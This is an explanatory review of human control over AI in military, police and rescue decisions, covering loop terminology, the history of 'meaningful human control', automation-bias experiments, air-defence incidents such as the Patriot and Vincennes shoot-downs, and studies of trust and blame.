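# Human control over AI in security: what user studies, ethics and law each say

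## Security decisions and the ways people and machines share them

Human control over AI in security is the extent to which people direct, supervise and can stop machines that take part in life-and-death decisions. Armed forces, police, border agencies and rescue services use such machines to recognise people and objects, to rank options for a commander and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets. Nearly everyone in the debate wants some human involvement, but they disagree about how much is enough. Experiments with users, ethical analysis and legal analysis all bear on that question.

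A security setting is military, police, border, emergency or rescue work in which a decision can endanger or save lives. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same scope but leaves out border work. For example, soldiers kill combatants and put bystanders at risk, and a rescue leader weighs the danger to the rescuers against the danger to the victims or picks whom to reach first. When somebody dies as a result, people want to know whether the death was legitimate, who is accountable and whether to punish anyone.

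AI is attractive in security work because commanders and operators often have to decide quickly and under stress, with too little information or far more than they have time to read, and the people on the ground may be in danger. Christen and colleagues point to bomb disposal robots, which reduced US Army deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Armed forces also want to save money and staff, increase their strength with many cheap systems, and depend less on communication links.

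Some reasons for making a system autonomous conflict with human control. If a system is meant to react faster than a person can, having a person check every reaction removes that advantage. Nobody can check a system that keeps working after an enemy has jammed its communications link. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists both difficulties as open questions.

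Two kinds of system recur in the debate. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person who activated it may not know precisely what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if a person makes the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

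Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes on military AI, objects to saying that a machine "decides" anything, since it only executes processes. That seems right, but the word is hard to avoid. Christen and colleagues use "AI decision" to mean a conclusion that an AI system reaches and that has consequences in the world. This weaker sense is enough for questions about control.

### Who oversees and who acts

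People design every AI system, choose its training data and decide whether to use it on a given mission. If all of that counted as control, every weapon would be under human control and there would be nothing to debate. Christen and colleagues therefore set aside design and the strategic choice to use AI, and look only at tasks within a mission, such as taking a position in combat or recovering people from a collapsed building.

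Decisions within a mission can be divided into two levels. At the oversight level, a commander chooses tactics that have a reasonable chance of fulfilling the mission, while someone else decides whether the mission itself makes sense. At the operative level, others carry out those tactics. When a drone maps a disaster area, for example, its speed, height and flying time are operative decisions, but sending it up again in the hope of finding more victims is an oversight decision.

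Either a human or a machine can fill each level, which gives four arrangements. Human over human is the ordinary chain of command. It is usually clear who may decide what, and the law already distinguishes war crimes that result from a commander's failure from those that result from a soldier's. In the human-over-machine arrangement, or supervised machine, the machine decides first and a human may veto its decision. Most of the current debate concerns this arrangement.

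Christen and colleagues propose reversing these roles. In their "machine over human" arrangement, the human decides first and the machine may object or veto, because they think this order ties the moral choice more firmly to a person. In 2023 they set aside "machine over machine" as a distant possibility.

Christen and colleagues rightly call the division into levels stylised. In their main example, the machine picks the place to bring down a hostile drone, which looks more like choosing tactics than carrying them out, and the person who "oversees" it confirms or changes the choice. As they acknowledge, the real difference between the supervised machine and the machine as checker is the order of the decisions. The order matters because a human who decides second may have a veto and not use it. Christen and colleagues expect that in practice the machine's decision will tend to override the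 supervisor's judgement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers more often speak of a loop. A human is in the loop if they must approve each action before the machine takes it, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop (some write "off") if they cannot intervene in time.

These terms are coarse. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, use a finer scale for weapons, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The loop terms map onto it roughly like this:

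| What the program does | What the human does | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Plays no part in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack | In |
| Suggests several targets | Chooses which one to attack | In |
| Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | In |
| Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | On |
| Selects and attacks within the mission set at activation | Nothing further | Out |

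The phrase "in the loop" covers three rather different jobs. Two of them are choosing from a list, which requires comparing the options, and approving a single proposal, which requires only that the person find no objection.

Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends on how much time they have to override the machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes two hypothetical weapons that each make the final decision on a specific target. Nobody can override weapon A, so the human is out of the loop. Somebody can override weapon B, but only within a very short window. That person is nominally on the loop, but is actually out of it if the window is too short to notice a mistake, understand it and react.

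Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a scenario in which a drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and its operators receive a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die. The request for approval made it look as if a human were in the loop, but silence had the same effect as a yes. According to the essay, asking only whether this operator had control is the wrong question. That is a fair challenge to any analysis that leaves design out, as Christen and colleagues' does, because somebody must have decided beforehand what the drone would do if no answer came.

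### A drone on its way to a stadium

Christen and colleagues illustrate the supervised machine with a case worth describing in detail, because experimenters, ethicists and lawyers can all ask their questions about it.

A drone that may be carrying a bomb is flying over a populated area towards a sports stadium. A defence system can take it down using its own drones, which have net guns, but any bomb on board will probably explode when it hits the ground, so people may die wherever it falls. The system tracks the attacking drone, predicts its path, and combines this with the defence drones' positions and population density data to calculate crash zones with low expected harm. It then selects one. A human operator sees the options and the system's choice, and can confirm the choice or veto it and pick another site.

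Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, turned the case into a computer simulation, with advice from drone specialists at the Swiss defence department. Participants played the operator and had 30 seconds for each decision. For some of them the expert, a human or an AI, only gave advice; for others the expert decided and the participant could veto. Each decision involved three sites, and the participant knew only how many people were at each one and how likely they were to be killed. One example ran as follows:

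- an 83% chance of killing 34 people
- a 51% chance of killing 87 people
- a 48% chance of killing 92 people

Multiplying the two numbers for each site gives about 28, 44 and 44 expected deaths. An operator who wants the fewest expected deaths would bring the drone down at the site with 34 people. An operator who wants the best chance that nobody dies would choose the site with 92, assuming that the people at a site live or die together, though this adds about 16 expected deaths. Neither choice is a blunder, and the researchers made sure that the expert never gave clearly bad advice, so the case in this form presents a dilemma and does not test whether anyone would catch a malfunction.

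Christen and colleagues add a version that goes wrong. The system chooses a park because the data show fewer people there than at the other sites. The operator, in a hurry and preoccupied by the recommendation, does not check who those people are. A kindergarten is holding its annual garden party in the park, and many children die.

In this version the machine's choice goes ahead because the operator does nothing. The experiment provides little evidence about such operators, because Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 47 of 475 participants (about one in ten) who did not decide in time. That is a sensible way to clean data, but a real operator might also run out of time.

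If the machine acted as a checker, the same system would show the predicted path and possible crash sites without recommending anything. The operator would choose, and the system would step in only if it detected signs of an error due to stress or the choice was clearly wrong.

It is not obvious which level of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale should apply to such a system. They are willing to consider supervision with a veto for purely defensive weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets. The stadium system is also defensive, but it selects which bystanders to endanger, so it fits the exception less well.

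### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase that dominates this debate, "meaningful human control", goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works to prevent harm from weapons. The UK government had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The statement to Parliament and the doctrine note could both be true if "human control" meant only that a person set some parameters of the mission, so Article 36 added the word "meaningful".

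Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Under its requirements, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a given object, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and execute the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

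The term seems to have originated with the NGO Article 36. UNIDIR credits the organization, as does Wood, who names its member Richard Moyes. Christen and colleagues instead trace the term to the UN talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, but the convention's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons came a year after Article 36's paper. The talks did help to spread the phrase, since many states at that meeting welcomed it as a basis for discussion.

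The idea spread from weapons to medicine and driverless vehicles, and then to AI policy in general. Christen and colleagues trace it through principles from Google, IBM and Intel, and through documents of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU's expert group on AI. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has changed its wording to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too political. The group's talks have produced no binding rules, and in November 2026 states agreed only to continue them for two more years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

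The phrase "meaningful human control" probably caught on partly because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini say its "constructive ambiguity" could help bridge states' positions, but in the same text they call the requirement "little more than an empty box". Burri, who co-wrote *Who is controlling whom?*, had earlier described the term as having no substance. In 2014, UNIDIR noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether the human was supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

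"Meaningful human control" is used in conflicting senses, to justify both banning autonomous weapons and permitting them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so by definition no fully autonomous weapon can be under such control. Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control with nobody in or on the loop, if the people who launch it have set its targets and limits tightly enough beforehand.

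The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh quote its delegation to the UN talks explaining that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes might have control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Article 36's remark about the button makes a very similar point. But the delegation added that automation can itself implement human judgement, an argument Article 36 set out to resist.

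The charge of emptiness is about half right. Article 36 did say what it wanted, but it didn't supply a threshold, and the stadium case shows why that matters. The operator takes a positive action, at least if the system waits for a confirmation, and may well be accountable. But it is unclear whether three head counts and three percentages amount to "adequate" information about the target area. They would not have revealed the garden party, and the 2013 paper does not specify how much more the operator needed to see.

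UNIDIR replies that IHL works despite undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Philosophers have since tried to make the idea more precise by requiring that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its action trace back to a person who understands it.

### Can, should, must

Much of the confusion about human control comes from using one phrase for three questions. The empirical question is whether a person with a screen and 30 seconds can tell a good crash site from a bad one. The ethical question is whether a person should have the last word on whom to endanger, even if the machine would choose better on average. The legal question is whether the law that applies to that operator at that time requires a person to have the last word.

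The evidence for "can" is behaviour. Researchers need to know how often and how quickly people spot a machine's errors, compared with what, and whether the participants resemble real operators. Tolmeijer and colleagues, for example, recruited members of the public online, with an average age of 26. The evidence for "should" is argument, which means stating a principle, working out what follows from it in particular cases, and testing whether it still holds when the details change. Opinion surveys are less helpful here. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention the dispute over whether a "majority ethics", which takes the most popular option as the right one, would protect the fundamental rights of minorities. The evidence for "must" is treaties, statutes, judgments and the practice of states. There is plenty of this evidence even without a dedicated treaty, since existing international humanitarian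 law applies to autonomous weapons.

Answering one question leaves the others open. Suppose experiments showed that stadium operators hardly ever veto a bad choice. One could conclude that the operator is useless and should be removed, that operators need two minutes instead of 30 seconds, or that nobody should use the system over a city. The experiments alone would not show which conclusion is right. Likewise, even an excellent argument for giving a human the final decision does not make anyone able to decide well.

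Whether an attack is legal is also a separate question from whether it should be launched. The Ministry of Defence thought an attack without human authorisation could be legal. Article 36 thought such attacks unacceptable and at odds with the nature of international humanitarian law, but conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack, so it asked for a new treaty.

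The three questions are connected in one way. It is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to supervise a machine that no one can supervise, so firm evidence from user studies that people cannot do it would be a problem for an ethical or legal requirement that they must. The evidence would not settle whether to drop the duty or to keep it and leave the machine switched off until people can supervise it.

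## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

A supervisor has to be able to foresee a machine's mistake and overrule the machine to prevent it. The operator in the stadium case might see nothing odd about the park, or might have doubts and still let the machine's choice stand.

Researchers test foresight by showing people part of what a machine does and asking whether it will succeed. The more often people guess correctly, the more predictable the system is. To test overruling, researchers usually let people answer a question on their own, show them the machine's answer, and let them answer again. People who give up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence is better. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it,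 is called algorithm aversion.

In these tests of overruling, the human answers first and the machine then agrees or disagrees, so the set-up is more like a machine checking a person than a person supervising a machine. The stadium operator, by contrast, sees the machine's choice before forming a view, which may make that choice harder to resist. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about people supervising machines, which is what most of the debate concerns.

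### Predicting a crash landing

No supervisor can foresee everything a machine will do, so a standard for how much foresight is enough is useful. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used human beings as the standard, since people already supervise other people. If a machine is harder to predict than a person, it should also be harder to supervise.

Researchers recruited 119 students in Zurich and taught them a video game called lunar lander, in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to set it down between two flags before time runs out. Each student played 30 rounds. The game is difficult, with an average success rate of 10.5%, and most students never landed.

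The students then watched recordings of other landings, 20 by a human operator and 20 by an AI, a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the landing, and the student had to predict whether the ship would land safely. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that the human and the AI each succeeded in 60% of their landings. Only some students knew whether the human or the AI was flying. The students could earn money for correct predictions, but they did not find out during the task whether they were right.

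| Landings to predict | Correct when the AI flew | Correct when the human flew |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, pilot not known | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failures, pilot not known | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students predicted the AI less well in every row, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Their predictions for the AI were correct about 59% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but slightly worse than predicting success for every landing. That approach would have been correct about 60% of the time, although it would have missed every crash.

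For a supervisor, false alarms matter as well as misses. Students who knew that the AI was flying expected a crash in 54% of the landings that failed and in 38% of those that succeeded. For the human pilot, the figures were 66% and 30%. Their warnings about the AI were less reliable, since slightly more than half were false alarms, compared with about 40% for the human pilot.

Afterwards the students guessed how many predictions they had got right. Their guesses were the same for both pilots, so they had not noticed that the AI was harder to predict. The guesses were close to correct for the AI and slightly too low for the human pilot. Kandul and colleagues worry that people who do not notice such a difference in predictability will see no reason to address it.

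The researchers attribute the gap to different landing styles. The AI tended to fly outside the flags, touch down there and slide across the ground to the middle, while humans often tried to steady the ship above the pad before descending. Students who did not know who was flying also found the AI harder to predict, so the label "AI" cannot be the cause. This result fits the researchers' explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody trained a second AI to land the way people do. Such an AI might have been as predictable as a person.

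Students who were better at landing the ship did not judge other players more accurately, though they thought they did. For every 10 points by which a student's own landing rate was higher, the student claimed about 2 points more correct predictions. This is a weak test of expertise because so few of the students could land the ship, but it suggests that learning to do a job is not the same as learning to supervise a machine that does the job differently.

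### Overruling a robot that guesses

Foreseeing a machine's mistake helps little if the person then defers to the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how often people in charge of a simulated armed drone would defer to a robot whose advice was worthless.

In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. Every image carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot then agreed or disagreed. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

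The robot claimed to analyse the images, but it disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whether or not they were right. It also told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants never learned whether they had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

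In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-size robot or a projection of it. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often they deferred to it. In the second, 423 American adults took part online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
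| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Anyone who ignored the robot would have kept roughly their original accuracy, but people in the second experiment did worse than a coin toss when it disagreed with them. Random objections can lower accuracy this much because people who are usually right have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

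Participants who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident to begin with. In the first experiment, they initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept their own answer. Their confidence after switching was 48, so they adopted the robot's answer without much faith in it. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though its agreement was as random as its disagreement. This may also be a problem for supervision, because operators who are wrong have even less reason to recheck their answer when a machine agrees with them.

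A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants who worked with a faceless device that displayed its verdicts in a text box changed 65.1% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for a robot that talked and had a face. How capable participants thought the machine was mattered more. On average, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9.

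Participants gave up the answer "enemy" more readily than the answer "civilian". This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that bad advice is more likely to stop people from striking than to make them strike, at least in a simulation where they have just seen pictures of children.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, but it seems more reasonable from the participants' position. They were only moderately sure of their own answers and could not look at the symbols again. Their partner claimed to be built for the task, and six disagreements in 12 rounds were weak evidence that it was guessing. The experiments therefore show how readily unsure people defer to a machine, but not whether people would ignore plain evidence they could see. They also do not show that people defer more to machines than to other humans, because no participant received advice from a human.

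### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with both human and artificial advisers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

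Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

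People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, counting rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Counted the same way, the figure for Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment is about 30%, so the two results are not far apart. The 58% given for that experiment covers only rounds in which the adviser disagreed. Some of the changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so the 23% is not a rate of mistakes.

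Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they followed the AI more often than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than a partly trained analyst.

For their main result, they estimated how often people with different levels of background in AI would change their answer on an AI's advice. They measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a middling amount, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know.

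The curve is suggestive, but it shows how often people switched, and less switching is an improvement only if the advice is bad. Better support comes from an analysis of participants who had done badly in practice and started with a wrong answer. When an AI offered them a correction, their accuracy rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top end of the scale also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

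A more basic problem is that the participants were bad at the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect real operators to differ from the public on such a task, but their next study gives some reason to doubt that.

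### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians.

The researchers tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice score. Without that adjustment, these switches occurred in 3.9% of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and 9.0% of the civilians'.

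Judging by the number of rounds, all these percentages include cases where the participant had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it. If so, the share of correct answers that participants gave up must be higher than 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets still did better than the civilians, probably by more than these percentages show, because the civilians seem to have started with more wrong answers.

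The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. One would want an operator to make this distinction, although in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, which would make it much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even those who had been right from the start.

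The study cannot establish that West Point's training caused the cadets' lower error rate, as the paper acknowledges. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and lived in nine countries. The cadets were more often men, knew more about AI and were better at recognising the aircraft. They still made fewer errors after statistical adjustment for several of these differences. However, in the same analysis neither practice score nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protects people, though the analysis tested for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

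Cadets are closer to real operators than a cross-section of the public is, but they are still students, and these took part for a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers and on mid- and late-career officers. These groups have more experience, but they may also have spent years with systems that nearly always worked.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The machines in the experiments above were wrong far more often than any system an army would want to buy. The lunar pilot crashed in 40% of its recorded landings, and the advice from Holbrook and colleagues' robot was no better than chance. People supervising a more accurate system might catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though it would make fewer of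 them.

The aircraft advisers and the drone robot only simulated image analysis, so a newer model would not have changed what participants saw. However, participants could not ask for reasons, whereas current systems can explain their recommendations and answer questions about them. This difference matters more than the age of the technology, because fluent explanations might help an operator notice a flawed recommendation or might make it more convincing.

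### When the operators were soldiers

Real incidents involve trained crews, real weapons and lives at stake, which laboratory experiments lack. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined how people worked with four of them in incidents that brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They used documents such as official inquiries and press reports, and did not test operators.

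One of the four is the Patriot, an American missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each as an aircraft or a type of missile and shows it as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the operators make every decision to fire, so they are in the loop. In automatic mode, once the operators have set the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action. They are then on the loop and have a few seconds to veto.

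Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal, received no response and launched. Another battery later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot noticed the radar and destroyed the battery. The second aircraft shot down was a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in the two shoot-downs, which were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the operation.

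The soldiers who killed the Tornado's crew acted on a machine's wrong classification, as participants did in the experiments. It is less clear that they showed automation bias, which requires that they had better evidence to go on. Even sceptical soldiers might have found little on the screen to contradict the classification. A British inquiry listed the classification criteria, the soldiers' training, the identification procedures and the condition of the Tornado's own identification equipment among the contributing factors.

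Any overreliance on the Patriot was the US Army's. According to Bode and Watts, the Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the crews' experience and training. The person who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an organisation tells soldiers, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. Laboratory studies of individuals will miss such errors.

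People can also go wrong when the machine's data are right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Bode and Watts' account, which draws on the Pentagon's investigation, does not support that reading, because Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type.

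Aegis showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told their captain it was descending. Aegis had also automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. He had about four minutes between the airliner's first appearance on radar and the decision to fire. It is hard to say whether the crew trusted the machine too little or misread a confusing display, and these problems need different remedies.

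More recent crews have had even less time. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Its operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to get authorisation, but could not reach the chain of command. It is still unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this shifts the blame for a badly designed system on to the people at the bottom of the hierarchy.

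They argue more broadly that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors whose job is both minimal and impossibly complex. In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail and the situation around them, and can scrutinise the machine's decision. Most participants in the experiments would not meet these conditions either. Holbrook and colleagues' participants, for instance, knew nothing about how their robot worked and could not check what it told them.

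These cases cannot show how often operators fail, because Bode and Watts selected them because they ended in disaster. When an operator vetoes a bad engagement, no disaster follows and there is seldom an inquiry. But the cases do count against the objection that people in the experiments would have been more careful if real lives had been at stake. Real stakes also bring stress and fear of attack, and the investigators of the *Vincennes* thought that stress had probably contributed to the error.

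### Training, explanations and pauses

Training is the most obvious remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The cadets did better than civilians, but it is unclear why. Practice at landing the spaceship did not make the Zurich students better at predicting crashes. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would assign operators at random to different kinds of training and then count the errors they catch. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but warn against treating it as a cure.

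What the training teaches probably matters. If a machine is hard to predict because its behaviour is unfamiliar, operators need to see many examples of it succeeding and failing, with feedback, rather than practise the task more themselves. Kandul and colleagues gave their students no feedback during the prediction task, so their experiment does not show how much people could learn this way.

Another common proposal is to have the system explain its output. Kandul and colleagues point out that people can sometimes predict a system from its past accuracy without understanding how it works, so an explanation is not always necessary. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research found that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can even increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged users to question the output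 and check it independently. In the stadium case, that might mean showing the operator a live picture of the park, which would help more than a paragraph on why the software chose it.

A third idea is to make people stop and think. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the machine gives its advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who used such measures to reduce overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues did not test either measure on decisions to kill.

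The drone study's own results give some reason for caution about relying on a pause. Participants had as long as they liked to think and committed to an answer before the robot spoke, yet most changed it when the robot disagreed. Without a comparison group that heard the robot first, we can't tell whether this order helped, but it was clearly not enough. A pause is probably most useful when the operator can spend it looking at something new, and these participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen.

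Pauses and extra checks also take time. After the shoot-downs of 2003, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging a target. That gave them a second opinion, but ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", according to an Army psychologist quoted by Bode and Watts. The crews also received slightly longer training of much the same kind. The US Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis display after a seven-year research project that followed the *Vincennes* disaster, and this change did not slow the operators down.

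*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining training, design and organisational processes, based on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. That is sensible, given how many causes the Patriot inquiry found. But a commander still wouldn't know how many errors a trained crew with a better display and a clear procedure would catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant occasional errors in a system that usually works and test its operators under the time limits they face in service.

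## Studies of whom people trust and whom they blame

Researchers measure attitudes as well as errors, because they cannot tell from error counts how much people will choose to hand over to a machine or whom they will hold accountable when it kills somebody. An operator who thinks an AI is more competent than a colleague may check it less, and a commander who expects the public to blame the software may use it more freely.

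Tolmeijer and colleagues measured both trust and reliance, because the trust people report doesn't always match how they act. They define trust as a belief that someone or something will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as following advice.

### The same advice from a person and from a machine

In the other half of their experiment, different participants worked for a rescue service in a scenario where toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory. A drone could carry gas masks to only one of three places in time. One set of options used the same numbers as the stadium example, except that the percentages were chances of saving people. The operator had to choose between being fairly sure of helping the group of 34 and helping more people on average by going to one of the larger groups.

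Each of the 428 participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order. Half of each expert's suggestions favoured the surest option and half favoured the best average result. The human and the AI gave advice of equal quality. Participants then rated both experts on a trust questionnaire covering capability and moral qualities such as sincerity and integrity. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they held each expert "morally responsible for the collateral damage".

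| Average rating | AI expert | Human expert | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust overall | 5.36 | 5.11 | 0.24 |
| Trust in capability | 5.66 | 5.15 | 0.52 |
| Moral trust | 4.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Moral responsibility | 2.64 | 4.39 | 1.0 |

The effect size (Cohen's d) is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Since the AI's advice was no better than the human's, its higher capability rating probably reflects what people expect of an AI.

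The result for moral trust is harder to interpret. Participants could mark any item "does not fit", and on average about 121 did so for each moral item when rating the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The AI's moral ratings also varied almost twice as much as the human's, which would happen if people who rejected every moral item counted as zeros. In that case, the AI's lower average could largely mean that many people do not think a machine can be moral or immoral, rather than that they have less moral trust in it. Tolmeijer and colleagues leave both readings open.

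The researchers also report that participants accepted the AI's suggestions more often than the human's, but this is true only of the last two of the four decisions. Participants rejected the AI's suggestion in 52%, 55%, 39% and 38% of cases, in order, and the human's in 50%, 49%, 46% and 43%. The averages are nearly the same, at 46% for the AI and 47% for the human. The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with these percentages, since the 6-point gap in the second decision was reported as not significant and the 5-point gap in the fourth as highly significant. It is safer to conclude that participants showed no general aversion to the AI, although the researchers had expected one.

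Participants overruled both experts surprisingly often, given that neither ever gave clearly bad advice. Some of this was probably moral disagreement. For example, someone who always prefers the surest option would reject about half the suggestions, whoever made them. People may also feel freer to overrule an expert on a question of values than on a question of fact, such as whether an image showed enemies or civilians.

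Trust and reliance did not differ significantly depending on whether the expert advised or decided. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that the level of control may matter less than the debate assumes, as long as a human is ultimately responsible. This goes too far, because the two arrangements were nearly identical for the participant. In both, the expert's choice stood unless the participant picked another site, and participants were told that they were ultimately responsible. A comparison with a machine that nobody could stop might have produced a different result.

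### Who gets the blame

Participants held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the human expert or the AI expert. They assigned the AI little responsibility, but rated its programmer's responsibility at 3.69 and its seller's at 3.81, both lower than the human expert's 4.39. The researchers did not ask about anyone who had trained or appointed the human expert, so it is unclear whether total blame differed between the human and AI cases.

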